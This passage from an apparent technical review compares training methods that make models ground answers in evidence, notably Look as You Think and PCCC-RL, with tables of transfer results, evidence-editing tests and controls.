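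To measure transfer, they trained on scientific papers and tested on Wikipedia pages. Accuracy counts answers that match the reference, and a box is correct if it overlaps the annotated one by more than half:

| Training | One page, accuracy | One page, boxes | Several pages, accuracy | Several pages, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answer only | 67.7 | – | 54.1 | – |
| None, reasoning with boxes | 60.4 | 2.2 | 54.9 | 11.0 |
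| Supervised, on papers | 66.0 | 29.4 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| *Look as You Think*, on papers | 67.7 | 35.6 | 57.3 | 21.4 |
| *Look as You Think*, on Wikipedia | 73.6 | 53.7 | 64.5 | 38.0 |

The ability to mark the evidence transferred better than accuracy did. On single pages, training on papers improved the boxes about two thirds as much as training on Wikipedia did, but the trained model was only as accurate as the untrained model answering without boxes. With several pages, accuracy rose by about 3 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by more than 5.

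This is good evidence that the full method transfers better than supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, at least from papers to Wikipedia. It doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the reward, because the supervised model learned to give an answer and a box directly, and so also lacked the reasoning and Gemini's examples. On familiar types of document, removing the reward for matching steps to boxes lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 points, but the transfer comparison didn't include a model trained without that reward.

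Liu and colleagues also say that a model trained on a mixture of all the datasets generalises across domains, but that mixture included the test domains. The boxes also don't show whether the model's answers depend on the regions they mark. One could test that only by masking those regions and asking again.

### Editing the evidence after training

In the most direct recent test, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (June 2026), Meng, Sun and colleagues trained agents that can search, read a passage, check a claim or give a final answer. An attempt earns 1 if the answer is correct and the agent names the complete set of supporting evidence, and 0 otherwise.

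Their method, PCCC-RL, applies something like a removal test to the agent's decisions instead of its documents. It returns to a saved point in an attempt, runs both the action the agent took and an alternative, and lets a frozen copy of the agent finish the attempt from each. The difference between the two final scores is the credit for that action. If a search for the founder's birthplace leads to a fully supported answer and the alternative doesn't, the search gets a credit of 1.

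Replaying every decision would take too much computation, so a small predictor estimates each action's credit and the method replays only some of them. For a replayed action, it uses

credit = prediction + (observed difference − prediction) / probability of replay

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the observed difference is 1 and the method replays such actions a quarter of the time. The estimate is 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4 for a replayed action and 0.2 for one that isn't replayed. The average estimate is 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1, which matches the observed difference even though the prediction was poor. However, the correction is occasionally very large and can dominate an update.

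With Qwen2.5-7B, 56.7% of HotpotQA questions and 36.8% of MuSiQue questions received both a correct answer and complete evidence. A control that replayed decisions on the same schedule without the correction scored 52.5% and 33.0%. Each method was run eight times, so these differences are fairly secure. C3, an earlier replay method, came within a point on both datasets.

Meng and colleagues then edited the evidence, which they had not done in training. For each type of edit they wrote 300 pairs. The agent should keep its answer after a paraphrase or an irrelevant addition, and change it or decline to answer after the others. The share of correct responses was:

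| Edit | No replay | Replay without correction | C3 | PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 91.0 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Evidence deleted | 63.5 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Relation changed | 58.8 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| Scope changed | 50.6 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Value changed | 61.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 71.0 |

In one pair, the first passage says that Mara Lin founded the Cedar Museum and the second says that she was born in Bellhaven. When the second passage was removed, the control still gave Bellhaven as the founder's birthplace and cited the first passage. The PCCC-RL agent replied that the evidence identified the founder but not her birthplace. The agent did worse with changes of scope. When "none of the six sensors passed" was changed to "not all of the six sensors passed", it answered that some had passed, which doesn't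 follow.

These edits test dependence on evidence far better than accuracy does, and the PCCC-RL agent followed the evidence more often than the controls. It still responded wrongly to three in ten of the edits that should have changed its answer. The table also lacks a model trained on correct answers alone, because even the agent without replay was rewarded only for complete evidence. The table therefore shows the benefit of assigning credit to decisions, but not how much rewarding evidence contributed.

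The evidence for transfer to another task is mixed. On ASQA, which needs longer answers, 83.4% of the PCCC-RL agent's citations supported their claims, compared with 78.6% for the control, replay without correction. But human raters found unsupported material in 25 of the PCCC-RL agent's 200 answers and in 21 of the control's. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, PCCC-RL had fewer answers with unsupported material than the control, 21 compared with 34 out of 400.

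Two experiments bear on whether the credit has to be correct. In a single update from the same checkpoint, shuffling the credit between actions of the same type cut the gain from 0.57 to 0.03 points on HotpotQA and from 0.53 to 0.16 on MuSiQue, though the second difference is within the variation between runs. A full training run with shuffled credit would be stronger evidence. In the other experiment, corrupting 20% of the labels that the agent's claim checker produced in training shrank the lead on MuSiQue from 3.9 points to 0.1. The benefit therefore depends on good labels, so the method would work less well where nobody can supply them.

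The ranking of methods in the study also depended on the computation budget. All the reinforcement learning runs generated 100 million tokens, but PCCC-RL used about 14% more computation than training without replay. When Meng and colleagues compared methods at equal computation on MuSiQue, PCCC-RL narrowly led a version that replays decisions uniformly, by 36.8 to 36.3. When both methods had about 60% more computation, PCCC-RL trailed by 36.8 to 39.5.

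### Other base models

The training method also works on another model family and on a model twice the size, though the benefit is somewhat smaller on harder questions. Meng and colleagues repeated their training on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, with three runs each. Compared with replay without correction, the gain on HotpotQA was 4.1 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, close to the 4.2 for the original model. On MuSiQue, which has the harder questions, the gains were 2.5 and 2.7 points, down from 3.9.

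The labels may not transfer between models. CREDIT has to create new labels for each model, and stored removal scores also have to be recomputed. Annotated boxes and supporting passages can be used for every model because they record what supports the answer rather than what a particular model used.

Results on models of up to 14 billion parameters are also weak evidence about the best current models. The *VisualFLIP* comparison suggested that those models have less to gain from the training.

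### The tests side by side

The table lists what each method trained on, what its developers or later researchers tested it on, and which controls they used. A dash means no such test is known. The last column includes only tests of whether answers depend on the evidence, not judgements of whether a citation supports a claim.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Control | Dependence measured afterwards |
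|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT, SCR | VQA-CP | VQA-CP, with different common answers | Irrelevant and random regions | Only with the trained gradients |
| VisFIS | Image questions | The same datasets, familiar and shifted | Random labels | With measures close to its own losses |
| Explanation regularisation | Short movie reviews | Other kinds of review | No highlights | Yes, with other attribution methods |
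| Gradient penalty with harmful changes | Images with known shortcuts | Images with the shortcut removed or changed | Each part alone | Partly, with noise |
| CTRL-RAG | HotpotQA, MuSiQue | Seven datasets, including both of these | Correctness and citation rewards | Only with the trained quantity |
| SelfCite | 2,000 long documents | LongBench-Cite | Randomly shifted citations | – |
| PAPO | Image questions | Several image benchmarks | No masked image | – |
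| CED | COCO photographs | Nine image benchmarks | Correctness reward | – |
| EASE | Image questions with boxes | 11 image benchmarks | Random boxes | Yes, by masking the evidence |
| CREDIT | Four types of source | New questions and three new types | Shuffled labels | Yes, but with the test that made its labels |
| *Look as You Think* | Scientific papers | Wikipedia pages | Supervised fine-tuning | – |
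| PCCC-RL | HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2Wiki | New questions, edited evidence, ASQA | Matched replay; shuffled credit for one update | Yes, by editing the evidence |

The last column is empty for SelfCite, PAPO, CED and *Look as You Think*. CTRL-RAG's average is a weak test of transfer because two of its seven datasets were also used for training. EASE comes closest to the full standard because it used wrong labels in training and an independent test afterwards, but it did not test on a new kind of material. CREDIT went furthest in testing new types of source, with mixed results.
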